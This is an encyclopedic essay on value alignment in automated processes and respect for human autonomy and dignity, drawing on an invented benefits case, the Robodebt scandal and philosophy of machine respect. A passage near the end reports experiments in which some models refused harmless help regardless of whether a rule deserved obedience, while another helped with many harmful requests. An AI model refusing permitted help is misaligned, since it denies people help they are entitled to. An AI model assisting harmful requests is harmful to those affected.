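# Value-aligned automation: what it means for automated systems to respect human autonomy and dignity, and how that aim has been specified

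## What value alignment means for an automated process

Value alignment is the fit between what an artificial system does and the values it ought to serve. The term comes from research on artificial intelligence (AI), where it usually concerns one machine and the goal its designers gave it. But the results of most automation depend on people and rules as well as on the machine, as when a benefits office pays or refuses a claim, a warehouse plans its shifts by software, or a care robot helps someone out of bed. An automated process is the software or machines together with the staff, rules and institution through which they decide or act on people.

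The values at issue are human autonomy and human dignity. Autonomy is a person's capacity to govern their own life by values they hold as their own. Dignity is the equal worth that every human being has and cannot lose. Philosophers dispute what each requires, but these definitions are enough to begin with.

### Where the term came from

In 1960, before the term "value alignment" was in use, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote that people who start a machine they cannot easily interfere with need to be certain that the goal they have given it is "the purpose which we really desire". Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, begin with that remark and pair it with a 2019 warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that people may inadvertently "imbue machines with objectives that are imperfectly aligned with our own". AI Impacts' *Stuart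 Russell's description of AI risk* summarises the danger as a machine that is very good at making decisions but has a utility function that does not quite match human values, which are themselves hard to define. A utility function is the numerical score the machine tries to maximise.

The origin of the name is less certain. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, traces "the value alignment problem" to an essay that Russell published in November 2014. *Value alignment problem*, a project page from the research centre LCFI, also credits Russell. But in another LessWrong discussion, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a participant who had asked Russell says he denied coining the name. Someone else in that discussion remembers Russell suggesting the word "alignment" to a research institute in 2014. These are recollections, and they establish little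 more than that the term was in use by 2014.

In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell uses "value" in a technical sense from economics, close to utility, which measures how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". Russell was not proposing to install a moral code. On that reading, an aligned machine gives people more of what they prefer. But people can prefer things that damage their own or other people's autonomy and dignity, which are values in the ordinary moral sense. Gabriel and Ghazavi similarly object that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical. They argue for what they call social value alignment, in which AI systems embody principles that the people living with the consequences widely endorse.

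Russell noted in a set of lecture slides that value alignment is necessary "even for subintelligent systems" in human environments. Most of the software in a government office fits that description.

### The parties to a decision

Gabriel and Ghazavi observe that technical work has mostly dealt with "one-to-one" cases, with one human operator and one AI agent. A traveller asking an assistant to book a flight fits this description, but a benefits claim does not, because the person whose life the decision changes gave no instruction, chose no objective and may never see the software.

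In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) extend alignment to four parties: the AI agent, the user, the developer and society. On their account, an assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense. It might favour the developer over the user by keeping people hooked, or society over the user by restricting freedom too far for a collective goal. It is also misaligned if it harms users or society and benefits nobody. They count welfare provision among the fields where misalignment has already happened, and specify that the algorithms there "performed – or were used" in ways that fell short of basic principles.

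Their scheme suits AI assistants better than systems used in public offices. If the user is an official, a person claiming benefits counts only as a member of society, alongside taxpayers whose interests may differ from the claimant's. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) groups people differently. LaCroix calls those who create, deploy, regulate, use or profit from a system its shareholders, and those who live with its effects its stakeholders. The two groups overlap, and LaCroix expects the most serious misalignment where they do not. A system can be transparent and perform almost perfectly but still be misaligned, because it pursues one group's goals at the expense of another's. LaCroix would therefore ask whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost", rather than whether it is aligned.

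### A benefits claim from form to payment

In an invented case, a woman loses her job in a bakery and fills in an online form to claim help with her rent. Software checks her identity and compares the income she declared with payroll records, and a statistical model then scores how likely the claim is to contain an error. Under a rule that the agency's managers wrote, claims with a low score go straight to payment. Claims with a high score go to a caseworker, and nothing is paid until the caseworker has approved, corrected or refused the claim. The software then produces a letter. If the woman disagrees, she can ring a helpline or appeal.

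The agency is the deployer. It put the system into service, set its rules and answers for its decisions. The contractor that runs the software from day to day is the operator, although in a smaller office the deployer may also be the operator. The caseworker, who works with the scores, is the user. The claimant is the decision subject, the person about whom the process decides, and is also a user while she fills in the form. Her partner, whose wages count towards the household's income, is a decision subject who has never used the system. The company that built the model is the developer, and its work on the system may have ended years ago.

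Now suppose that the model flags every claim that contains an error and no others. It flags the woman's claim because she typed the wrong leaving date. Her payments stop in full because the managers' rule applies equally to mistakes and fraud. She has to wait six weeks for a caseworker because the agency cut posts when it bought the software. The letter tells her that her claim is under review but doesn't mention the wrong date, which she could have corrected in a minute. By the fourth week she owes rent and has borrowed from a brother she had meant to stop depending on.

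For six weeks she could not manage her own affairs because nobody had told her what was wrong, and the agency treated her as a suspect over a typing error. An engineer who tests the model will find nothing wrong with it. The harm came from the suspension rule, the staffing and the letter, all of which the agency could fix without changing the model's code. Conversely, an attentive caseworker with enough time may catch a poor model's mistakes before they affect anyone. Tests of the model alone are therefore weak evidence of how well the process treats people.

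### Human autonomy and system independence

Engineers also use the word "autonomy" for a property of machines. Gabriel and Ghazavi cite the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, for whom an autonomous system is one that can change its own state without directly responding to something outside it. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes automated systems, which follow fixed rules (a driverless underground train, for instance), from autonomous ones, which make their own decisions and usually learn. The least autonomous of these work out how to reach a goal that someone else set. More advanced systems also set themselves sub-goals, and the most advanced are robots that keep learning for as long as they run and discover new goals as they do so.

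For simplicity, this section calls this property system independence and uses the word autonomy only for people. An increase in one does not necessarily reduce the other. The benefits process has very little independence, since it uses fixed rules and a single score, yet it took away a woman's control of her affairs for six weeks. A wheelchair that steers itself round obstacles is more independent than one that a carer has to push, and its rider may well go out more often and at times they choose.

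### Values, norms and requirements

Autonomy and dignity are too general to build into a system directly. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, draw on the social sciences to separate values, which are abstract goals that hold across situations, from norms, which are expectations about proper conduct in a given role and setting. They give equality as an example of a value and disclosing one's sources as an example of a norm. A requirement is narrower still, specific enough for an engineer to build or a manager to write into a procedure, and for an inspector to check afterwards. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, use the term "contextualisation" for interpreting a value in a particular setting, and list goals, norms and design features as the forms it takes.

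In the benefits case, autonomy might lead to the norm that the agency tells claimants what is wrong in time for them to correct it. A matching requirement could be that no payment stops until ten days after a letter has named the disputed entry. Each step can lose part of the original aim. For example, a letter that names the entry as "field 14B" meets the requirement but doesn't help the claimant understand what is wrong. An agency that reports full compliance with its requirements has therefore not yet shown that it respects anyone's autonomy.

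The organisation that deploys a system also has values. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI agents, argues that a system for a specialised task has to fit both the values of the organisations involved and the norms of the wider society, and that these can conflict. In recruitment, the survey puts legal compliance, equality and privacy before better hiring results, which the system may pursue only once those come first. A benefits agency's care for public money is a legitimate value, but someone still has to decide which other values it may override.

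### What recent reviews say alignment is

McKinlay and colleagues gathered 172 papers in a search that ended in November 2023 and analysed 85 of them in full. Definitions varied widely, and some papers gave none. Researchers often treated values, goals and preferences as interchangeable. The review defines alignment as an ongoing process between humans and machines that has to express abstract values, apply them in different settings and balance the conflicting demands of different groups. The journal version of March 2026 keeps this definition.

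The process is iterative, they argue, because a good fit between a system and people's values does not last. A care robot may need different priorities for a patient and, moments later, for the patient's nurse. Different people come to have a stake in a system, existing stakeholders change their minds, and a society's values change over decades. The process is also two-way, because people adapt to machines as well as machines to people, and people may drift away from values they would rather have kept. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, 2024) reaches a similar view after reviewing over 400 papers, and includes in alignment the work of helping people and societies adjust to AI. Including that work deserves some suspicion in a benefits office, where claimants quickly learn which answers get a form through without the agency having to learn anything from them.

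This literature is of limited use for understanding autonomy and dignity. McKinlay and colleagues excluded papers on AI governance and papers about a single value before their full analysis. Most of the papers they read dealt with alignment between only two agents, and discussions of stakeholders concentrated on developers and users, with little about decision subjects. Dönmez and Falenska found a comparable gap in 281 papers on language technology. When their annotators labelled what each system was supposed to be aligned on, "underspecified" was the most common label, and the papers often left unclear whose judgments the system should follow. The annotators read only titles and abstracts, so some of the full papers may be more specific than their labels suggest.

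Complete alignment may be impossible. van Lier and colleagues give four reasons: no authority can represent everyone when it chooses the values, any selection leaves out or misranks some values, values change, and engineers may be unable to encode them in all their complexity. They write about learning robots, but the first three reasons apply equally to an office that follows a rulebook. They argue that the remaining misalignment is acceptable only if the risk of harm is limited and justified, and the assessment of that risk is open to revision. McKinlay and colleagues also accept some misalignment. An image generator whose style a few users dislike does not harm them, and they can go elsewhere, but a system that pushes one group towards longer prison sentences is unacceptable however well it suits everyone else. A benefits claimant's position is much closer to that of the defendant than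 to that of the image generator's user, because she has no other office to go to.

### Older design principles and newer guidelines

The idea that designers should consider technology and organisation together is decades older than the alignment literature. Sociotechnical design developed around conventional workplaces and their information systems, and its best-known statements of principle date from the 1970s and 1980s. In *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, Herrmann (2024) compared eight of these principles with guidelines for "human-centred AI", the usual name for ethically oriented design that starts from people's needs. A literature search covering 2014 to 2024 led to 18 papers, from which Herrmann extracted 44 points and sorted them into eight groups. Autonomy has its own group, which includes human agency, oversight and a stop button,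 while dignity is one of eight entries under fairness.

The two traditions overlap most on openness. Transparency in AI guidelines is close to visibility in sociotechnical design. Both mean that people can see how work proceeds and why a result came out as it did. Writers on human-centred AI look mainly to technical features to provide this, such as software that explains its output, but Herrmann argues that the whole organisation has to contribute, so that a person who cannot follow the explanation on the screen can ask a human expert. Herrmann also argues that autonomy depends more on how an organisation arranges its work than on the design of an interface.

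The older tradition also has a gap. Its methods centre on the interests and well-being of people who work inside the system, and Herrmann concludes that it underrates fairness to those outside. The comparison is one researcher's sorting of existing lists, and Herrmann helped write the sociotechnical one, but the gaps are easy to recognise in the benefits case. Better explanations on the caseworker's screen would not have shortened the six-week queue or made the letter more informative. A sociotechnical redesign might have made the caseworker's job much better and still left the woman from the bakery waiting for her rent.

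## Why an efficient system need not be an ethically acceptable one

The agency that left the woman from the bakery without rent money for six weeks could still report that its new process was more efficient than the old one. It employed fewer caseworkers, its software read every claim on arrival, and her wait cost the agency nothing. Efficiency is how much of a given objective a process achieves per unit of cost, time or labour. A process is ethically aligned if it treats everyone it affects acceptably, whatever its output. The agency's efficiency figures could therefore all be accurate without showing whether its process was ethically aligned.

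Comparing the efficiency of two processes means comparing how well they reach a goal that someone, usually the deployer, has already set. That goal doesn't include the interests of the people the processes make decisions about, such as a claimant's interest in knowing why her payments have stopped, unless someone adds them. If this is right, a process can become more efficient without anyone checking how it treats people, so a gain in efficiency does not show that the process is ethically aligned.

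An efficient system can easily treat someone badly, even under the definition used in welfare economics, which counts a claimant's losses. Under that definition, an arrangement is efficient when no change could benefit one person without harming another. If helping a destitute claimant would cost taxpayers anything at all, leaving her destitute can be efficient. People also care about more than welfare. In the textbook chapter *Technology & Human Dignity*, Schultz-Bergin notes that most of us object to lying to an adult even for her own good, and that respect sometimes means letting people make bad decisions.

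The second premise has exceptions. The rider of a self-steering wheelchair chooses the destination, so the chair's efficiency in getting there is fairly good evidence that it serves the rider well. A legislature may also set a system's goal, as it does for most benefits. But engineers and managers rarely work from the statute itself. They work from a budget measure, a contract or a target that the deployer drew up, which may not reflect the statute's purpose.

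On the third premise, *Design for Human Autonomy* (Pesch, van de Poel and colleagues, 2025) observes that designers usually consider efficiency, comfort, safety and sustainability, but not autonomy. It suggests that people in modern societies take autonomy so much for granted that designers may not recognise it as a value at all. This observation does not come from a survey of designers. The white paper also describes automated greenhouses where wearable devices replace inefficient ways of recording data, while performance rankings set workers competing with each other. A manager could measure the improvement in record-keeping exactly without ever asking whether the workers accept the rankings.

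### Robodebt

From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated programme for recovering overpaid benefits, known as Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, made 57 recommendations, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview of the case. Staff of the Department of Human Services devised the scheme when the government wanted to cut spending and had promised to crack down on welfare cheats. It became the main part of a May 2015 budget package that ministers expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The aim of cutting spending was set before anyone had considered how recipients would fare, and the Commission found that the department consulted no outside body with an interest in welfare.

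The department compared the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office with what each recipient had declared. Where the two differed, it wrote to the recipient, telling them to go online and explain. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often a whole year. Where the average exceeded what the recipient could earn in a fortnight without losing benefit, the software recorded an overpayment and raised a debt.

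A hypothetical student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year. For the other half she earns nothing, claims benefit and truthfully declares no income. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year. Averaging spreads this over 26 fortnights at A$500 each, so she seems to have concealed A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work. The law based entitlement on actual fortnightly income so that people got help when they earned little. In Austaxpolicy, the researcher Whiteford, who reported to the Commission on averaging, explained that the method assumed stable earnings all year. That assumption holds for few people without standard full-time hours, and least of all for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

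In earlier years compliance officers had also matched the two sets of records. They picked out about 20,000 files a year with large discrepancies, read each one, contacted the recipient and, if that settled nothing, required the employer to supply details. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notifications a week. The recipient now had to disprove the debt, sometimes for work done five years earlier, although the department's website had advised keeping payslips for only six months and some employers had closed. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department had the power to demand the same documents itself.

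Staff left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters to force people online. Many letters went to addresses that former recipients had left years before. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department had reason to expect that averaging would decide most cases. By late January 2017, it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of the people the online system had dealt with.

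In late 2014, lawyers at the department responsible for benefits policy warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet a few months later did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The Royal Commission concluded that by the beginning of 2017 it was apparent that the scheme was unfair, probably illegal and cruel, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then. The government instead defended it for nearly three more years. In November 2019, shortly before settling a test case in the Federal Court, it announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on employers' tax data. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) reported that two of six people referred by the Royal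 Commission and investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct.

According to Beach's (2026) Federal Court judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. In 2020 it undertook to refund the money and cancel the unpaid debts. The court approved a first class-action settlement in 2021, which added about A$112 million. The Commission then uncovered thousands of documents that supported a new allegation that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The parties agreed to a second settlement in September 2025, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. It is worth up to another A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for compensation.

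The second settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the first payments are scheduled for October 2026 to March 2027, and payments for individually assessed claims will follow from mid-2028. Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the firm that financed the case has appealed over its share.

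### If every debt had been correct

LSJ, an Australian law journal, reported that a submission to the Commission accused the system of putting efficiency above the rights of the people it dealt with. But Robodebt was inefficient. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries. The Australian Greens' policy page *Robodebt* cites a Commission finding that the scheme cost the government A$565 million net. An advocate of efficiency could therefore answer that Australia needed a more competent version of the scheme.

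Suppose the system had calculated every debt correctly to the cent, and parliament had authorised every step. There would have been no averaging errors, and several software faults would also have been absent. The system sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and sometimes counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match an employer's name.

The illegality would also disappear. It was separate from the inaccuracy, since an averaged figure could match a steady worker's real earnings and still not prove a debt. The department also added a 10% penalty without evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income, and its letters implied that people had to answer, though it was not relying on any legal power to make them do so.

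Much of what was wrong with the scheme would remain even if it had calculated every debt correctly. The debt notices gave no explanation, so people who did owe money could not find out how much or why. Some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. Others faced a sudden demand for money they had spent years before, or had to ask a former employer for records and so reveal that they had been on benefits. The Commission wrote that the scheme "made many people feel like criminals". It also found, in a passage that Beach quotes, that a minister had abused public power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

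Reversing the burden of proof was partly a failure of accuracy and partly a failure in how the system treated people. It produced false debts because people who could not find their payslips lost by default. Even if the debts had been correct, people would still have had to reconstruct several years of earnings that the department could have looked up itself. The older practice, in which an officer asked the employer, was more accurate and easier on the recipient, so the same remedy can sometimes address both kinds of failure.

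The terms of the second settlement reflect the same division. Some people, after a proper recalculation, owed at least as much as the government had taken from them. They can still receive A$1,000 if they show that the unlawful demand caused them loss or distress that the scheme recognises. Others answered the same kind of letter, and the department based their debts on the income details they supplied. They get nothing because their debts were never calculated by averaging, although much of their ordeal was the same. One of them objected that it was unacceptable to leave their "pain and anguish" uncompensated when they had done nothing wrong. Beach understood the point but found the exclusion fair.

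Pro Bono Australia, a news outlet for the charity sector, blames Robodebt's failure on how the policy was formulated, and contrasts it with earlier failures in which a government carried out a reasonable plan badly. Whiteford (2021) also argues that Robodebt differs in important respects from the policy failures that scholars had described before. Their view fits the argument about efficiency, because better execution would not have changed a plan to extract A$1.7 billion with as little contact as possible with the people paying it.

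### Markets, voters and courts

An obvious objection to the third premise is that societies can make a deployer's goals reflect people's claims even if the deployer doesn't care about them. For example, a company that treats its customers badly loses them. This pressure works best when the person affected pays for the service and can go elsewhere. A benefits claimant doesn't pay and can't go elsewhere, and when an employer buys software to sort job applications, the vendor's customer is the employer, not the applicant.

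Voters may not remove a government for treating benefit recipients badly, because recipients are a minority and the rest of the electorate may prefer the savings. In January 2015 a newly appointed minister promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The Royal Commission heard evidence that welfare fraud was minuscule, and it blamed politicians of both main sides for giving the opposite impression because it was useful in campaigns. Elections are also slow. The government set up the Commission in August 2022, almost three years after the scheme had ended.

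The best case for the objection is that courts did stop Robodebt, but members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, had already been setting debts aside for years on the ground that averaging alone proved nothing. The department corrected each of those cases and kept averaging for everyone else. Pro Bono Australia cites a newspaper's count of 76 such decisions, none of which the government appealed, although an appeal would have led to a published ruling. In August 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that the practice was not permissible, but nobody finalised the draft or acted on it. Two people's applications to the Federal Court in 2019 finally changed the government's position.

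These institutions are therefore some of the "somebodies" in the third premise. They can add decision subjects' claims to the end that a process serves, but their existence is poor evidence that they have done so in a particular case. They also differ in which claims they can address. A court, for instance, can enforce a legal right to an explanation, but it can do little about a letter that is humiliating but lawful.

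### When speed is a form of respect

If the woman from the bakery had received her money in a day, she would not have borrowed from her brother. An office that takes ten weeks to pay a benefit leaves people dependent on others and unable to plan, even if its staff are courteous. Some gains in efficiency are therefore also gains in respect, and it is a mistake to treat the two as opposites. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes the Royal Commission's view that automation, when done well, can make public services "faster, cheaper, quicker and more accessible".

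Fast payment respects the claimant because she needs the money, not because it lowers the cost per claim. Robodebt raised debts far faster than compliance officers had, and the speed made matters worse for the people who received them. An assessment of speed should therefore consider what a process does quickly and for whom. In *Design for Human Autonomy*, Pesch and colleagues include a discussion of drones that carry vaccines and blood to places lorries cannot reach, where speed plainly serves the patients. Its author still wants the communities concerned to have a say in when and how relief agencies use the drones, because an urgent need can become an excuse for experiments on people in no position to refuse.

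Where speed and careful attention conflict, a deployer can let the person choose between them, as the second Robodebt settlement does. An eligible claimant can take a fixed payment of A$1,750 or A$1,000, depending on the category, or wait for an individual assessment that may award far more, including up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Beach thought this struck the right balance between efficiency and individual attention. But some claimants have less of a choice than others. One objector pointed out that many people had been too poor to see a doctor at the time, so they have no evidence of the harm and are left with the smaller fixed payment.

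### Weights, constraints and changed ends

If efficiency does not include autonomy and dignity, a deployer has to relate them to efficiency in some other way. In *Design for Human Autonomy*, van de Poel distinguishes four ways designers handle conflicting values. They can convert the values into a common measure and look for the best total, set a minimum for each value, spell the values out differently so that the requirements no longer clash, or invent a design that avoids the conflict. These suggest three broad options for automated processes. Autonomy and dignity can be weights in the objective, constraints on it, or reasons to change the process's purpose.

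An invented claims office, for example, receives 10,000 claims a month and has to choose between two systems. System A costs €2 a claim and wrongly refuses 3% of claims, without giving reasons. System B costs €6 a claim, gives reasons and allows an appeal, and leaves 1% of claims wrongly refused. B costs €40,000 more a month and avoids 200 wrongful refusals, which works out at €200 for each one avoided. A is still cheaper per correct decision, at about €2.06 against €6.06 if neither system makes other mistakes, so counting accuracy as part of the output does not change the ranking.

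If the office uses weights, it puts a price on each wrongful refusal and adds the total to the system's monthly cost. At €150 per wrongful refusal, A costs €65,000 and B costs €75,000, so the office buys A. At €250, A costs €95,000 and B costs €85,000, so it buys B. The two cost the same at €200. The office can also put a price on explanations. Suppose that, besides those wrongly refused, another 2,000 claimants a month are rightly refused, so that A leaves 2,300 refusals unexplained. Even at €150 per wrongful refusal, the office then buys B if it values each explanation at more than about €4.35.

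Weighting is attractive because it makes the trade-off explicit. An office that picks A on cost has in effect priced a wrongful refusal at no more than €200, a figure it may be reluctant to defend to someone who has lost a month's rent. But the office is setting the price of a harm that the claimant bears. The result can also change for reasons unrelated to the claimant. If a cheaper supplier brings A down to €1 a claim, the turning point rises to €250, although a wrongful refusal does the same harm as before.

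A similar calculation is possible for Robodebt. The cabinet proposal expected gross savings of A$1.1 billion from 866,857 reviews, or about A$1,270 each, so if harm is weighed against savings, any lower average harm would have seemed worth inflicting. *Questions without notice*, published by the Attorney-General's Department, records the Attorney-General telling parliament in 2025 that the scheme's greatest harm cannot be measured in money. Some philosophers go further and deny that dignity is a quantity. The compensation does not prove them wrong, because a court awards money when it has little else to give, and paying the award does not entitle an agency to do the same again.

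A constraint rules out certain options before anyone compares their advantages. If the office may not refuse a claim without giving reasons and allowing an appeal, it cannot choose A, whatever its advantages. People usually think about rights this way. As Schultz-Bergin notes, we hold that some rights may not be infringed even for the public welfare. Several recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme take this form. Where government automates decisions, the Commission recommends a clear path to review, a plain account of how the process works, and business rules that independent experts can inspect. It also recommends that staff stop recovering a debt while the person disputes it, unless the law expressly allows them to continue. Legal rights to human review are also constraints.

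Constraints have their own weaknesses. A third system that cost €3, gave reasons and allowed appeals but left 5% wrongly refused would satisfy the rule and cost less than B. The office would then need a limit on errors as well, and setting it would mean weighing costs again. A strict rule can also bring back the queue. With only €30,000 a month, B can handle 5,000 claims and the other 5,000 have to wait. The office might rightly answer that parliament ought to give it more money, but that would not help claimants pay their rent that month.

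A process can also meet a constraint in form only. Robodebt gave people a chance to correct the figures and a right to appeal to a tribunal. But the Commission found it virtually impossible to tell from the department's documents what had happened, and a person who cannot tell how a debt arose will struggle to challenge it. The rule for the invented office is better because it requires both reasons and an appeal.

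Changing the goal means asking what the office is for. If its purpose is to get the right sum to every entitled household before the rent is due, then the office fails at its job when it wrongly refuses a claim. Under the earlier goal, a wrongful refusal was only a side effect to be weighed against other factors. The office could then consider options besides A and B, such as fetching payroll records itself so that people don't have to fill in the form, or paying a provisional amount while it checks.

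The Royal Commission made a change of this kind its first recommendation. It said that Services Australia, the agency that now runs the payments, should design its processes with a primary emphasis on the people it is meant to serve. This would largely have meant returning to the purpose already in the Social Security Act. People with irregular hours found it hard to report their earnings correctly. A department that aimed to pay people the correct amount would have put its effort into helping them report correctly at the time, so that fewer debts arose.

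Even with a new purpose, the office still has to decide how much delay to accept for more checking, and an agency can announce a new purpose while keeping its old savings target. The most defensible arrangement uses all three approaches in order. The deployer first chooses a purpose that decision subjects could recognise as serving them, then rules out treatment that no saving could justify, such as refusal without reasons, and only then compares the remaining options by their cost and the monetary value assigned to their harms. Such a plan could still include the A$1.7 billion saving as a forecast, but not as its purpose.

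It is uncertain how far reform can secure this. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that Australia's later legal changes better protect individual rights but do little about the more powerful structural causes. The Commission itself wrote that whether the public service can become robust enough to prevent another such scheme depends on the will of the government of the day.

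## Whether an automated system can respect a person

A rule that an agency must give reasons when it refuses a claim governs how the agency treats people. Software can follow that rule perfectly, but it is much less clear that the software respects anyone by doing so. This matters to whoever writes the system's requirements, because an instruction to respect people must be given to someone or something that can carry it out.

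### Recognition and appraisal

In 1977 the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished two attitudes that are both called respect. Recognition respect is the disposition to give proper weight to some fact about a person when deciding what to do, and to accept limits on one's conduct because of it. Appraisal respect is esteem, chiefly for someone's moral character. It comes in degrees, and people can lose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) describes the distinction as widely accepted and fundamental.

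The distinction explains how everyone can deserve equal respect even though some people behave better than others. A caseworker may think poorly of a claimant who lied on a form, but still has to give him a hearing and an honest explanation. The woman from the bakery needed the agency to take into account that she was an adult running her own life, who could have corrected a wrong date if someone had mentioned it. She did not need its admiration. The dispute about machines is therefore mainly about recognition respect.

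People also use "respect" to describe behaviour alone, as when drivers respect a speed limit. A machine can do this. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teenager who despises adults but is polite to a friend's parents in order to get the car. The teenager behaves respectfully but does not respect the parents, because the politeness does not come from recognizing that they deserve it.

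### The sceptical argument

On this view, respecting a person means responding to the reasons that the person's standing gives. Responding to such reasons requires grasping them, which automated systems cannot do, so they neither respect nor disrespect anyone. This conclusion is a problem both for critics who call an algorithm disrespectful and for companies that advertise one as respectful.

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that machines cannot grasp reasons. If a robot offers to carry a stranger's heavy shopping, the strain on the stranger's arms only triggers an instruction, whereas it would give a human helper a reason to act. Programmers can change what an algorithm does, but nobody can persuade it, and it cannot judge whether the objective they gave it is a good one. Véliz traces this to a lack of sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, without which values are at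 most items on a list with numbers attached.

Others reach a similar conclusion without relying on feeling. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a language model does not own its outputs as commitments, and that picking words partly at random is not choosing. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) makes the broader claim that systems built to optimise a score cannot respond to norms at all and are therefore instruments rather than agents.

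### Reasons without feelings

Semler (2025) gives the fullest reply to Véliz in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, which divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. An agent must notice the morally relevant features of a situation, treat them as counting for or against an action, and be able to change its decision accordingly. Semler imagines a man choosing between a quick way home that would injure a bystander and a slower one that would hurt nobody. He notices the bystander, counts the injury against the quick route, and takes the slower one.

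Semler argues that none of this requires consciousness. An agent can learn from a report that someone is in pain and give that fact weight in its decision without feeling anything. People sometimes make moral decisions without strong emotion, and their feelings can mislead them. Semler cites a claim that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than humans because they feel no fear or frustration.

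This is a good reason to doubt that feeling is necessary, but Semler admits that the argument is partly speculative. On Semler's account, no existing entity has moral understanding without consciousness, and cash machines and simple chatbots are not moral agents. The fixed rules and risk scores in the benefits office are not moral agents either.

The language-model agents of 2026 are a harder case. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Lazar describes tests of what he calls normative competence, "the ability to recognize, understand, and act on reasons". His laboratory gave models 1,000 short written cases and asked them to pick out the morally relevant features. Irrelevant detail barely affected their answers, and Lazar reports that models do better at this task than humans, including philosophers. These results are fairly direct evidence that models have the first of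 Semler's abilities, at least when someone has already put the situation into words.

The evidence that models act on reasons is weaker. In another of the laboratory's experiments, users asked for help getting around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, where helping would harm nobody. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved obedience. xAI's Grok helped more readily, including with many harmful requests, while Claude and Gemini were better at telling the cases apart. A model that refuses regardless of a rule's merits is not changing its decision in response to reasons. Lazar attributes this to the models' training rather than a limit on their abilities.

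*Against Coercion* (2026) sets a lower bar, arguing that weak responsiveness to reasons is enough and that current language models arguably show some already. It suggests that a model that tracks people's reasons in order to deal with them could also respond to reasons of its own. But recognition respect requires giving other people's reasons weight, and a con artist tracks those reasons very well without doing so. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints, which makes it hard to say what the model itself gives weight to.

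The claim that no automated system can grasp reasons is therefore no longer safe. Most office software still cannot, and it is an open question how far the best language models' grasp of reasons governs what they do.

### Disrespect without an attitude

A different objection is that respect and disrespect can exist without being anyone's attitude. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, laws and institutions can express them. A law against torture expresses respect for persons, and slavery was profoundly disrespectful whatever individual slaveholders felt.

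In *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems*, Seymour, Van Kleek and colleagues (2022) extend the idea of respect to artefacts. They borrow the political theorist Langdon Winner's example of bridges that the planner Robert Moses had built too low for buses, so that only people with cars could reach parts of the city. They also argue that voice assistants take enough part in social life for people to see them as respectful or disrespectful.

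Someone can feel insulted by a jammed door, so how people see a device does not determine whether it can respect or disrespect them. If a landslide had left the same low clearance under a road, nobody would call it disrespectful. The bridges express disrespect because of what the planners decided. The example therefore supports the narrower conclusion that people can show disrespect through things they build, and that this disrespect can continue long after the builders have stopped thinking about those things.

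The sceptical argument applies only to software. The staff who work with it can grasp reasons, so a benefits office can disrespect claimants even if none of its software can. This doesn't require anyone there to feel contempt, because ignoring a person's standing is also a failure of recognition. A manager who stops payments without asking how long claimants will have to wait has failed to recognise them in this way. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) observes that both sides in the debate about machine agency assume that the question is which properties the system has. But whether a person has been respected also depends a great deal on what the people around the system have done.

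### Ought-to-be norms and quasi-respect

Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, agree with the sceptic that present machines cannot literally respect or disrespect anyone, but argue that moral standards can still apply to machines. They distinguish "ought-to-do" norms from "ought-to-be" norms. Duties are ought-to-do norms about how to act, and only moral agents have them. An ought-to-be norm states how a thing should be. For example, a clock ought to show the time and a heart ought to pump blood, although neither has a duty to. If either fails, it is defective but not guilty of anything, whereas a river cannot even be defective.

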